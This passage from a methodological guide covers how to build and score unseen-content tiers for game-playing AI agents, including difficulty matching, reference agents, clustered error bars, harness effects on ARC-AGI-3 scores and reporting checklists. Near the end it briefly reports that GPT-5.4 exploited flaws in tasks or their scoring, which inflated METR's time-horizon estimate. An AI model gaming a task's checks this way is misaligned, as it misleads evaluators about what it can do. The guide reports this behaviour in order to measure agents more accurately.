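Each mode had only ten attempts, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues include the skeleton fight among the tasks that stayed fairly stable, but it had the second-largest fall.

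In the simple version of the bed task, the bed stands in front of the agent on an open plain. In the hard version, both are inside a furnished house, where GROOT sometimes used a chest instead of the bed or walked out of the door. Zheng and colleagues reasonably conclude that it had not learned the skill robustly, but the result doesn't show whether clutter or unfamiliarity caused these errors. The setting may not have been unfamiliar at all, since players usually put their beds indoors. Testing GROOT with a chest beside the outdoor bed, and with the indoor bed in an otherwise empty house, would help to separate the effect of clutter from that of the setting.

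In one of the two example set-ups for a sheep hunt, the agent has a diamond sword and the sheep is five blocks away. In the other, the agent has a wooden sword, the sheep is eight blocks away, and a wolf is nearby. A lower score in the second could come from the weapon, the distance or the wolf.

An earlier version of the framework, described in *MCU* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), included novelty among the six kinds of difficulty on which it rated each task. People gave high novelty ratings to tasks that players rarely do, such as killing a villager. Adding up the six ratings would make an unfamiliar task count as hard even if it took two seconds. The novelty ratings also describe what is unusual for players in general, which may differ from what was unusual in a particular agent's training.

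*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) is a suite of 37 small grid games with four levels of difficulty. Several settings increase together from one level to the next, such as the grid size, the number of objects, the amount of randomness and the length of the game. In a key-and-door puzzle, for example, higher levels have larger grids, more doors and more backtracking. A program generates new layouts at each level. Berseth checked the order of the levels on four agents, whose average success rates over all the games are below.

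| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained by reinforcement learning | 61% | 28% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini, with no training on the games | 49% | 33% | 22% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with no training on the games | 45% | 26% | 11% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on examples of good play | 65% | 47% | 37% | 30% |

All four agents did worse at each higher level, so the levels are in the right order for them. But the size of the drop varies between levels and between agents. From easy to medium, PPO lost 33 points and GPT-5 mini lost only 16, which reversed their ranking.

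PPO's results are also a rare measure of difficulty with familiarity held roughly constant. Berseth trained a separate PPO network for each game at each level, so the networks tested on expert levels had also practised on expert levels. The fall from 61% to 10% therefore can't come from a lack of exposure to the harder settings, though the harder levels may have needed more practice than the 2 million steps each network received. If Berseth had trained the networks only on easy levels, a fall on expert levels could have come from unfamiliarity, difficulty or both.

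Cai and colleagues varied difficulty within a task by distance, placing targets about 20 blocks away in easy versions and about 60 in hard ones. Distance is a clearer scale than four settings changed together, although a distant target is also more likely to be out of sight or behind a hill.

Cai and colleagues compared their agent with others on three groups of Minecraft tasks, which they describe as progressively more challenging. In the first, the agent interacts with any object of the right kind, for example by chopping down a tree. In the second, it must interact with a particular object it can see. In the third, the object is out of sight, and the agent receives a picture taken from another position with the target outlined. Most of the other agents succeeded only in the first two groups, while Cai and colleagues' agent succeeded in 48% of attempts in the third.

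Between the first group and the third, the task changes from finding a kind of object to finding a particular one, the target disappears from view, and the agent has to relate two camera angles. The third group also favours agents that can use a picture to identify the target. An agent built to follow written instructions might be good at searching for hidden objects but still fail because the instructions couldn't specify which tree to find. The groups show what the new agent can do, but they can't show which of these changes made the other agents fail.

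### Matching tasks in pairs

A designer can make the two regions comparable by pairing each task in region L with a similar one in region M. The most important properties to match are task length, target visibility, terrain, and number of steps. Here is a possible pair for an agent that, like Lumine, trained only in Mondstadt.

| Property | Cecilia in Mondstadt | Qingxin in Liyue |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a practised player | 40 seconds | 42 seconds |
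| Visibility | In view from the start | In view from the start |
| Terrain | One short climb | One short climb |
| Steps | Walk, climb, pick | Walk, climb, pick |

It's best to choose the tasks in region L first, then look for a matching task in region M for each one, and finish the pairing before testing the agent. The designer should write equally detailed instructions for both tasks in a pair. The result is the average difference in the agent's performance between paired tasks.

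Some of Lin and colleagues' difficulty measures would work well for matching. They counted the video frames that a task takes, measured how varied the player's key presses and mouse movements are, and drew a graph of the preparatory tasks. To make a bed in Minecraft, for example, a player needs planks and wool, and can get wool from sheep or from string. The number of items in the graph plus the number of links between them roughly measures how much planning the task requires. Lin and colleagues also rated novelty, but the designer should leave that rating out of the matching because the test is meant to vary novelty.

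Measurements of difficulty should come from practised human players or from the game itself. If the designer instead matched tasks by how often the tested agent succeeds, each unseen task would be paired with a familiar one at which the agent succeeds equally often, and the result would not show any drop in performance caused by unfamiliarity.

Matching narrows what the test covers, because some tasks in region L will have no partner. If Liyue's tallest mountains have no counterpart in Mondstadt, the designer must leave out the tasks set there, and the result applies only to terrain that both regions have. The unmatched tasks can still be useful in a separate group.

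A designer can sometimes find familiar and unfamiliar regions of similar difficulty within a single place. In research on robots that follow directions through photographed buildings, Zhang and colleagues divided training buildings in two and trained an agent on routes on one side only. The agent succeeded on 58.9% of new routes that crossed its training routes, 52.6% of routes on the other side of the same buildings, and 46.7% of routes in new buildings. The two sides of a building usually have a similar style and size, so the drop from 58.9% to 52.6% is less likely to come from a difference in difficulty than the drop from 52.6% to 46.7%.

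### Equalising equipment and categories

In gathering or navigation tasks, characters should have the same equipment in both regions, including tools. An agent with a stone pickaxe takes longer to mine a block than one with an iron pickaxe, so it is more likely to be attacked or run out of time. Enemies in later regions are often stronger, so in fights the designer should instead match the number of blows each side can survive, as with the wolves of equal strength.

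A difference in the mix of tasks, like that between Lumine's tiers, can make an agent seem to play better in unfamiliar territory. The designer can prevent this by giving each task category equal weight, averaging results within categories and then across them. The comparison should exclude any category that exists in only one region, such as Lumine's puzzles.

Berseth's averages for the four difficulty levels give equal weight to six categories of three to nine games, so each game in the smallest category counts three times as much as one in the largest. If a category has only two or three tasks, it's better to add more than to let one atypical task skew the average.

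### Does human difficulty predict agent difficulty?

Even well-matched regions can differ in ways that the designer hasn't noticed. To check for this, the designer can recruit people who have played neither region and see whether they find L harder. Half should start in M and half in L, since people learn quickly. SIMA 2's developers counted only the first attempts of new players for this reason. If newcomers score 6 points lower on the easy tasks in L, perhaps 6 of agent A's 15 lost points come from the region being harder.

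This correction assumes that tasks that are harder for people are also harder for agents, which is sometimes true. Xiao and Yang (2024), in *LLMs May Not Be Human-Level Players, But They Can Be Testers*, had language models play the word game Wordle and the card game Slay the Spire. The models played worse than the average player, but their performance correlated strongly with how difficult people found the challenges.

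The relationship between difficulty for people and difficulty for models is weaker in some other kinds of task. *RIDE* (2025) compares human difficulty ratings for mathematics questions with difficulty calculated from the answers of 35 models. The rank correlation was only 0.34, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical and 0 that they were unrelated. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, measures human difficulty by the estimated time a person would need. Of the tasks estimated to take more than two hours, 76% were also hard for agents. But of those estimated to take less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard.

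Some of the mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for models comes from comparing different kinds of task. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave 100 puzzles of five types to people and three AI models. They used people's response times and the length of the models' reasoning as rough measures of difficulty. Within each type, the two measures agreed fairly well, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. When they pooled all the puzzles, the correlations became negative, from −0.51 to −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles took people the longest, but every model's reasoning was shortest on them. Mazes led to the longest reasoning from the models and took people less time than average.

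Human newcomers are therefore a better guide to which of two mazes is harder for an agent than to whether a maze is harder than an arithmetic problem. A designer should correct for difficulty separately in each task category. If region L has more navigation and region M has more arithmetic, using a single human average across both categories could even adjust the agent's score in the wrong direction.

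Designers' difficulty labels need checking too. *Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (2026) describes tests of AI agents on computer networks, with tasks labelled easy, medium or hard in advance. Capable models almost always succeeded at one "hard" task, copying a network's list of addresses, but most of the smaller models failed another, finding the smallest set of subnetworks. Some weaker models also failed at "easy" comparisons. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) recommends starting from what is hard for a human expert and then testing several strong agents. It notes that an interactive text menu, which people find easy, can stop an agent completely.

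When designers measure difficulty by testing agents, the result also depends on which agents they choose. In *GameSWE* (2026), coding agents write modifications for twelve running games, with tasks calibrated to be about equally difficult across games. GPT-6 Astra completed all the Minecraft tasks and none of the Palworld tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed 93% and 40%. The average gap between two regions can likewise depend on the choice of agents, so it's better to test several and report their results separately.

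People who are new to a game still recognise some of the things in it. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) describes a simple game in which the player takes a key to a door while avoiding spikes. When the researchers replaced the objects with plain coloured blocks, people took more than twice as long to finish and died more often. The layout was the same, but people could no longer guess what the objects did. If region M has keys and ladders and region L has strange machines, newcomers will do worse in L partly because its objects are unfamiliar to them. Subtracting the newcomers' full drop in performance from the agent's would remove some of the effect the designer wants to measure.

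### Using a reference agent

A reference agent trains the same way as the tested agent, but also on the held-out content. Its performance in region L therefore shows how hard the region is for this kind of agent once the region is familiar.

*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets for testing models on new places, people and other sources of data, explains why unfamiliarity needs to be separated from difficulty. One dataset has photographs of wheat fields, with European fields for training and North American ones for testing. If the wheat grows more densely in the test fields, counting the heads is harder there even for a model that has trained on those fields. The drop from European to North American scores would then overstate the effect of unfamiliarity. *WILDS* recommends comparing two models on the same test data where possible, one trained only on European fields and the other on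 fields from both regions. The model trained on both regions scored 63.3% and the other scored 49.6%. The test fields were therefore not too hard for this kind of model, and most of the 13.7-point gap probably arose because the lower-scoring model had not trained on North American fields.

Suppose reference agent B has trained on both M and L.

| | Region M | Region L | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, easy | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
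| Agent B, easy | 84% | 78% | 6 points |
| Agent A, hard | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Agent B, hard | 59% | 50% | 9 points |

B's drops estimate how much harder region L is when an agent knows it. Subtracting them from A's drops leaves the cost of unfamiliarity:

cost = [A(M) − A(L)] − [B(M) − B(L)].

On easy tasks, this is (85 − 70) − (84 − 78) = 9 points, and on hard tasks it is (60 − 40) − (59 − 50) = 11 points. Of the 45-point drop from A's easy tasks in M to its hard tasks in L, 25 points therefore come from the harder tasks, 9 from the greater difficulty of region L, and 11 from unfamiliarity.

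The simpler comparison in *WILDS* uses only the scores in region L, where B leads A by 8 points on easy tasks and 10 on hard ones. The longer formula adds one point to each lead because B scores slightly lower than A in region M. This formula assumes that having to learn two regions lowered B's scores as much in L as in M.

### What the correction assumes

A and B should have the same design, the same total amount of training, and the same mix of easy and hard training tasks. If B trains more, it may do better in L simply because it has had more practice overall. *WILDS* therefore usually replaces some of the original training data with data from the test region instead of adding to it. But this can leave B less practised in L than A is in M. If more practice would have raised B's score on easy tasks in L from 78% to 82%, the true effect of unfamiliarity would be 13 points instead of 9.

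Agent B should train in region L, but not on the test tasks. If it has practised picking the same plants used in the test, part of its advantage will come from remembering those tasks, and the performance drop attributed to unfamiliarity will be too large. The same rule applies to agent A in region M.

If the agents share a base model, its pretraining data may have included information about region L. The formula then measures what A lost because L was missing from its game training. An agent with no previous exposure to L in any form might lose more.

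The formula also assumes that the extra difficulty of region L lowers both agents' scores by the same number of points. This fails when scores are near 0% or 100%. If the tasks in L are so hard that B succeeds in only 3% of them, A can't be more than 3 points behind, however little it understands the region. If the tasks are so easy that both agents score 99%, a real weakness may not affect the score. Before testing A, the designer should choose or adjust the tasks so that B scores well away from both ends, perhaps between 20% and 90%.

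Even in the middle of the range, points can be a misleading measure. An alternative is the odds of success, the number of successes for each failure. On easy tasks, A's odds fall from 5.67 to 2.33, a factor of 2.43, and B's fall by a factor of 1.48. Dividing the first factor by the second gives 1.64 as the effect of unfamiliarity. On hard tasks, the same calculation gives 2.25 ÷ 1.44 = 1.56. The effect is slightly larger on easy tasks when measured in odds, but slightly larger on hard tasks when measured in points. The example therefore supports the claim that unfamiliarity lowers A's performance in region L at both levels of difficulty, but not that it does so more on hard tasks.

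The corrected figure is also less certain than the scores it comes from. It combines four scores, so if their errors are independent and their margins of error are equal, its margin of error is twice that of a single score.

### When a reference agent is too expensive

Training a second large agent may take as much compute as training the first. A test that needs less compute is to briefly continue training two copies of agent A, one on region L and the other on more of region M. The second copy is a control, because extra training on either region might improve the agent in L. If the first copy soon does much better in L than the second, unfamiliarity was probably a large part of the problem. If it doesn't, L may be hard, or the training may have been too short.

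The designer can also train small versions of A and B, and use the small B's drop to estimate how much harder region L is. This assumes that the same tasks are hard for small and large agents, which the designer can partly check by comparing them on the tasks in region M.

If a game has dozens of separate areas, the designer can choose at random which ones to hold out. The held-out and training areas will then have similar difficulty on average, and *WILDS* accepts a comparison without a reference model in such cases. With only two areas, random choice doesn't help, because one may still be much harder.

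An agent that can't benefit from knowing region M can also help separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. Zhang and colleagues trained a navigation agent without images, giving it only the written directions and the network of possible routes. It succeeded on 38.5% of routes in the training buildings and 41.0% in new ones, while the ordinary agent scored 56.1% and 47.5%. The routes in the new buildings were evidently no harder for an agent that couldn't see, which makes it less likely that harder routes caused the ordinary agent's drop. In a game, general models trained on neither region could serve a similar purpose if they succeed often enough for a difference to show.

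If none of these is possible, the designer can still publish the four crossed scores and the results of human newcomers. The designer could then report that agent A's success rate was 15 points lower on easy tasks in region L and 20 points lower on hard ones, without attributing the whole difference to unfamiliarity.

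## Running and scoring the tiers

After fixing the split and matching the tasks, a designer still has to decide how many times to run each task, which score to report, when developers may look at the results on unseen content, and what software and time limits the agent gets. A poor choice in any of these can create a false gap between the tiers or hide a real one.

### More tasks or more runs

Suppose an agent attempts 7 unseen and 8 familiar combat tasks five times each, the same numbers as in Lumine's unseen and simple tiers. It wins about 70% of the unseen fights and 85% of the familiar ones (both scores are invented). If all 75 fights were independent, the 15-point drop would have a 95% margin of error of about 19 points.

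But repeated runs of one task are not independent. An agent that can't hit a flying enemy will probably lose to it all five times, as Lumine did against the Eye of the Storm. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. At 0, the runs of a task are no more alike than runs of different tasks. At 1, every run of a task ends the same way. With k runs per task,

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ.

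Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 35 unseen runs are worth about 12 and the 40 familiar runs about 13. The margin of error for the difference is then

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 11.7 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 13.3) ≈ 0.33,

or 33 points. The true effect could be anything from a 48-point drop to an 18-point improvement.

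Even this is approximate, because 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which fits poorly with so few tasks. A wider distribution meant for small samples gives about 36 points. A designer can avoid both the approximation and guessing ρ by calculating one success rate per task and shuffling the labels "unseen" and "familiar" among the 15 rates. If many of the 6,435 possible arrangements produce a drop of 15 points or more, the observed drop could easily be luck.

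The next table shows how the margin changes with more tasks or more runs, keeping the same scores and ρ.

| Unseen and familiar tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 5 | 75 | 33 points |
| 7 and 8 | 10 | 150 | 31 points |
| 7 and 8 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 30 points |
| 14 and 16 | 5 | 150 | 23 points |
| 35 and 40 | 1 | 75 | 19 points |

Doubling the runs hardly narrows the margin, because more runs give a better estimate for the same seven unseen fights but no information about other fights. To cut the margin to 15 points with five runs per task, the designer would need about 33 unseen and 38 familiar tasks. New tasks take more work than new runs, since someone has to write, check and match them. A few repeats are still worthwhile, because they distinguish a fight the agent always loses from one it wins half the time.

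### What to treat as one cluster

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for language model tests whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. These errors account for correlation between results within a group. On some popular tests, they were more than three times as large as ordinary standard errors.

In a game, the cluster may be larger than a task. If four of the seven unseen fights involve the same flying enemy, the designer has sampled four enemies rather than seven, and should cluster by enemy. If all the unseen tasks are in one region, an error bar calculated from them cannot cover other regions. PHYRE's physics puzzles show how much this can matter, since the choice of held-out templates alone gave one agent's score a standard deviation of almost 10 points.

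Scores also vary between training runs of the same method. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained several methods many times on 26 Atari games and found that comparisons based on a few training runs could be misleading. They recommend confidence intervals from a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the training runs within each game and recalculates the overall score. They also recommend the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores so that a few extreme results don't dominate.

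Both recommendations need care on an unseen tier. The recommended bootstrap keeps the list of games fixed, so the interval shows how the score might change if someone retrained the agent, but not if the designer had chosen other games. To support a claim about new content in general, the bootstrap must also resample the tasks. The interquartile mean can leave out the unseen tasks that the agent always fails, which may be the most important results in the tier.

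Comparing two agents on the same tasks is easier. Miller recommends subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each task and calculating the error from those differences, which removes the effect of some tasks being hard for both. If the agents' task scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.6, the margin of error shrinks by 37%. The same calculation works across tiers if each familiar task is matched with an unseen one.

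ARC Prize's policy is to run each commercial model once on ARC-AGI-3. With 55 semi-private games, this is a sensible use of a limited budget, although levels within a game share mechanics, so results are naturally clustered by game. But a single run can leave odd results unexplained. In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 35.2% with the effort set to "none". Less reasoning may suit that harness, or one of the runs may have been unlucky. Repeating both runs would help to decide between these explanations.

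### Choosing the measure

The ranking of two agents can depend on how the designer summarises their results. Suppose agents C and D attempt equal numbers of collection and combat tasks in a new region. C succeeds in 90% of the collection tasks and 30% of the fights, while D succeeds in 20% and 50%. Human newcomers succeed in 90% and 20%. C has the higher average success rate, at 60% compared with 35% for D. But if the designer divides each success rate by the human rate for the same type of task before averaging, D scores higher, at 1.36 compared with 1.25 for C.

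| Measure | Agent C | Agent D | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on familiar tasks | 80% | 50% | C |
| Success on unseen tasks | 60% | 35% | C |
| Gap | 20 points | 15 points | D |
| Ratio of unseen to familiar success | 75% | 70% | C |
| Human-relative score, averaged over categories | 125% | 136% | D |

C is the better choice for someone who wants an agent that usually succeeds in the new region. D loses fewer points there, but it also scored lower on familiar tasks. The ratio of unseen to familiar success corrects for this, though it can mislead at low scores, since an agent that succeeds in 4% of tasks everywhere has a ratio of 100%. The comparison also depends on whether the designer counts successes or failures. C fails twice as often on unseen tasks as on familiar ones, while D fails only 1.3 times as often, so a ratio of failures would make D look more robust.

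D's high human-relative score comes almost entirely from combat, where it wins 2.5 times as often as the newcomers. This makes up for its failure to collect most of the items. If the designer capped each category at 100%, C would score 100% and D 61%. C would also lead, 109% to 64%, if the designer divided the overall success rates by the newcomers' average of 55%.

A human-relative score is most useful when tasks are measured in different units, such as points in one game and seconds in another. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. The agent gets full credit for a level if it matches the baseline, up to 115% if it takes fewer actions, partial credit if it takes more, and no credit if it doesn't finish. Later levels count more, and the share of levels completed limits the score for each game.

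The average person scores below 100% on this measure. ARC Prize sets the baseline at the median number of actions among people who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. By that estimate, a model that scores 38% is 10 points below the average tester.

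How efficient an agent appears also depends on which resource is counted. *ARC-AGI-3* counts only actions that affect the game, so an agent can reason or run simulations for any length of time between moves. At maximum effort with the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But its best-scoring run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

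For most unseen tiers, the clearest main result is the success rate on unseen tasks, shown next to the rate on familiar tasks, with both broken down by category. Readers can calculate a gap or ratio from these rates, but they can't recover the rates from a gap alone.

### Keeping the unseen tier for the end

Developers often save several checkpoints, which are copies of an agent from different points in training, and publish results for the best one. If they choose it by its score on the unseen tier, that tier becomes a development set, meaning content that guides the agent's design. The published score will then tend to be too high, even though the agent never trains on the tasks.

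Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true success rate of 60% on unseen tasks. If each checkpoint runs once on each of a tier's 46 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 7 points. If the ten errors were independent, the best score would average about 71%, which is 11 points too high purely by luck. In practice, checkpoints from one training run succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, so picking the best one usually inflates the score by less. Picking the best prompt, amount of memory or reasoning setting inflates the score in the same way.

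Retrying only the bad results is a less obvious form of selection. Zeng and colleagues ran their harness on each public ARC-AGI-3 game with one model, and if the score was below 80, they ran the game again with another model or setting and kept the higher score. They fixed this rule in advance and disclosed it, but it raises the average even if the second attempt is no better than the first. If every attempt at a game scores 70 or 90 with equal probability, one attempt averages 80, while the rule gives an average of 85. The result describes a system in which someone can see the score and order a second attempt, an option that a player meeting a new game doesn't have.

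The remedy is to split the held-out content into a validation tier and a test tier before development starts. For an agent trained in Mondstadt, Liyue could be the validation region and Inazuma the test region. Developers may test on Liyue as often as they like to choose checkpoints, prompts and memory settings, but they don't train on it. When the settings are final, they run the agent once on Inazuma and publish the result. ALFRED, the household-chores benchmark, has this structure, with seen and unseen rooms in both its validation and test sets.

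The two parts should differ from the training content in similar ways. A validation tier with new scenery but familiar enemies is a poor basis for choosing settings for a test with new enemies. The parts also shouldn't share enemies, plants or mechanics, or settings chosen on one will partly fit the other. Keeping them separate leaves fewer tasks for the final test and widens its margin of error. If the game has only one suitable unseen region, the designer can at least choose settings on familiar tasks that are not in the training data and save the whole region for the test.

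ARC-AGI-3's public, semi-private and private sets work partly like this. Its testing policy says evaluations are not a development tool, so companies should not expect repeated rounds of feedback. The public games are not a true validation tier, because anyone can train on them.

The foundation also treats a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores as a possible sign of leakage or overfitting. This sign is less reliable when scores approach 100%, since a model that solves nearly everything has almost no gap, with or without leakage or overfitting. It is also unclear which score should be higher. The policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public ones.

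According to Faisal, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to the two 2026 contests, about 12 per team, which left considerable room for selection. Frieder's best ARC-AGI-3 submission scored three points more on the public leaderboard than the winning entry did in the final scoring, so its own score presumably fell by at least three points in the final scoring. A fall of this size could come from choosing the best of several submissions, from differences between the games, or from both.

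### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Changing a model's harness can affect its score more than upgrading to a new generation of the model. In July 2026, OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

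OpenAI turned on two settings that were already standard in its products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about one-sixth as many output tokens. The settings contained no information about the games. OpenAI chose them after studying the model's attempts at this benchmark, but because they were already standard, that choice is only weak evidence of overfitting.

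According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standard approach, without settings specific to one provider, to keep comparisons fair. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it on the semi-private games with both the standard harness and a "provider adapter". The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

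| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are each the best result from six settings. Choosing the best setting matters little with the adapter, where all six scores are within about three points, but a great deal with the standard harness. The runs cost roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each with the adapter and $26,000 to $50,000 with the standard harness. All 12 exceeded the $10,000 limit in the foundation's testing policy, so a reader cannot learn a model's budget from the policy alone.

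The case for the standard score is that every model gets the same interface. The foundation believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. Adapters differ between companies, so a difference between two adapter scores could come from the software rather than the models.

OpenAI defends the adapter on the grounds that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and offers them to users that way, so removing the reasoning tests a model in a condition it was not built for. An identical interface can also treat models unequally if one is better at leaving notes for itself. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that the right harness depends on the claim. It recommends using the strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably choose when the aim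 is to show what a system can do, and fixing the tasks, scoring and budget when comparing systems, with a shared harness or a standard set chosen in advance.

Since the adapter adds no knowledge of the games, the 99.9% score is the better measure of whether Astra can learn unfamiliar games of this type. The standard score is better for comparing Astra with another model in the standard harness. Comparing one model's adapter score with another's standard score is a mistake. The Next Web points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, still eight times Sol's score.

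The foundation now publishes both. Faisal reports these figures from the results it released on December 4, 2026.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | None given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon score 20 points apart in the standard harness and less than three points apart with their adapters. The adapter scores show that both models can solve nearly all the games, but these scores are too close to the maximum to rank the models reliably. The standard harness still separates them, though its scores partly reflect how well a model manages its notes.

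### When the harness changes the gap

A fair comparison requires the same harness for every tier, but that may not be enough. An agent's trained weights already hold much of what it needs in a familiar region, but in an unseen one it has to remember what it has just discovered, so a harness with poor memory should lower its score more there. Suppose an agent scores 80% on familiar tasks and 45% on unseen tasks in a harness that discards its reasoning, and 82% and 74% in one that keeps it. The gap falls from 35 points to 8, so most of the original gap came from forgetting rather than from an inability to understand new content. Designers with enough resources should run both tiers in both harnesses.

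Changing one part of a harness at a time helps locate such effects. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games, adding each change to the ones before it.

| Change | Score afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness, with each screen as a grid of numbers | 13.33 | |
| Images instead of numbers | 47.32 | 33.99 |
| Longer action and time limits | 51.66 | 4.34 |
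| Continuous conversation with compaction | 65.82 | 14.16 |
| Two files for notes, with advice on modelling the game | 70.05 | 4.23 |
| Stored images of all past screens, which the model can inspect | 94.10 | 24.05 |
| Exact colour values of chosen pixels | 99.00 | 4.90 |

With only 25 games, the gains of four or five points could be due to chance. The larger gains also depend on the order of the changes, so each applies only to the harness in which it was measured. Images added 34 points at the first step, but when Han and colleagues put the number grids back into the finished harness, the model did about as well as with images. One possible reason is that a grid takes up about 4,000 tokens and an image about 308, so images left room for more history in a harness that kept truncating it. That advantage would have mattered less once the model had other ways to recover its history.

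### Time limits and doubtful successes

A time limit can also create a gap, because an agent in an unseen region has to explore before it can carry out the task. Suppose an agent completes 70% of familiar tasks and 40% of unseen ones within a minute, but 72% and 65% within four minutes. The agent is slower in the unseen region but can usually do the tasks. The designer can get all four numbers from one set of runs by using the longer limit and recording when each run succeeds. It also helps to count runs that ended at the limit separately from runs where the agent died or gave up. ARC Prize's leaderboard marks unfinished tasks as incorrect, which is reasonable for a ranking but hides this distinction.

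Limits on computation work the same way. OpenAI's playbook cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking skills in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. A score from such a test applies only to the budget used and isn't an upper limit on what the agent can do. Hardware can matter too. Frieder's competition system had nine hours on one graphics card, and one of its selected submissions switched to a different set of trained weights after six hours, so that submission's score comes from two versions of the network.

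Successes that result from a bug or an accident should not count. The evaluation group METR estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when reviewers excluded cases in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring. In a game, an agent might walk through a wall, trigger the victory message by accident, or defeat an enemy that is stuck behind a rock. If new regions have more bugs than familiar ones, counting such successes will make the agent seem better at handling unfamiliar content than it is. Reviewers should therefore watch a random sample of successes from each tier without knowing which agent they are watching.

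### What to report

OpenAI recommends that evaluators report the claim, the tasks, the tested system, its budget, their reasons for choosing the harness, and their checks for misleading results. The list below adds what a reader needs to interpret an unseen tier.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | The kind of new content the result is about, and whether the aim is to compare agents or to find out what one can do |
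| Split | The held-out regions, objects, enemies and rules, with the nearest familiar counterpart of each |
| Exposure | What the agent and its builders could have seen, who checked, and what remains unknown |
| Tasks | The number in each category and tier, and the reason for every exclusion |
| Difficulty | How the designer matched the tiers, with scores for human newcomers or a reference agent |
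| Agent | Model version, reasoning setting, and number of separately trained copies |
| Harness | Prompt, form of the observations, memory, tools, internet access, and any difference between tiers |
| Limits | Time, actions, tokens, retries and cost; whether the game pauses while the agent thinks; how many runs reached a limit |
| Runs | Runs per task, what varied between them, and how crashed runs affected the score |
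| Scores | Success rates for every tier and category, before any gap, ratio or human-relative score |
| Uncertainty | Margins of error, the cluster behind them, and whether they cover new tasks or only new runs |
| Selection | Every setting chosen with unseen results in view, and how many times anyone ran the test tier |
| Doubtful successes | How many runs reviewers watched, what they rejected, and the score with and without those runs |
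| Raw results | The outcome of every run, with recordings where publishing them would not reveal private tasks |
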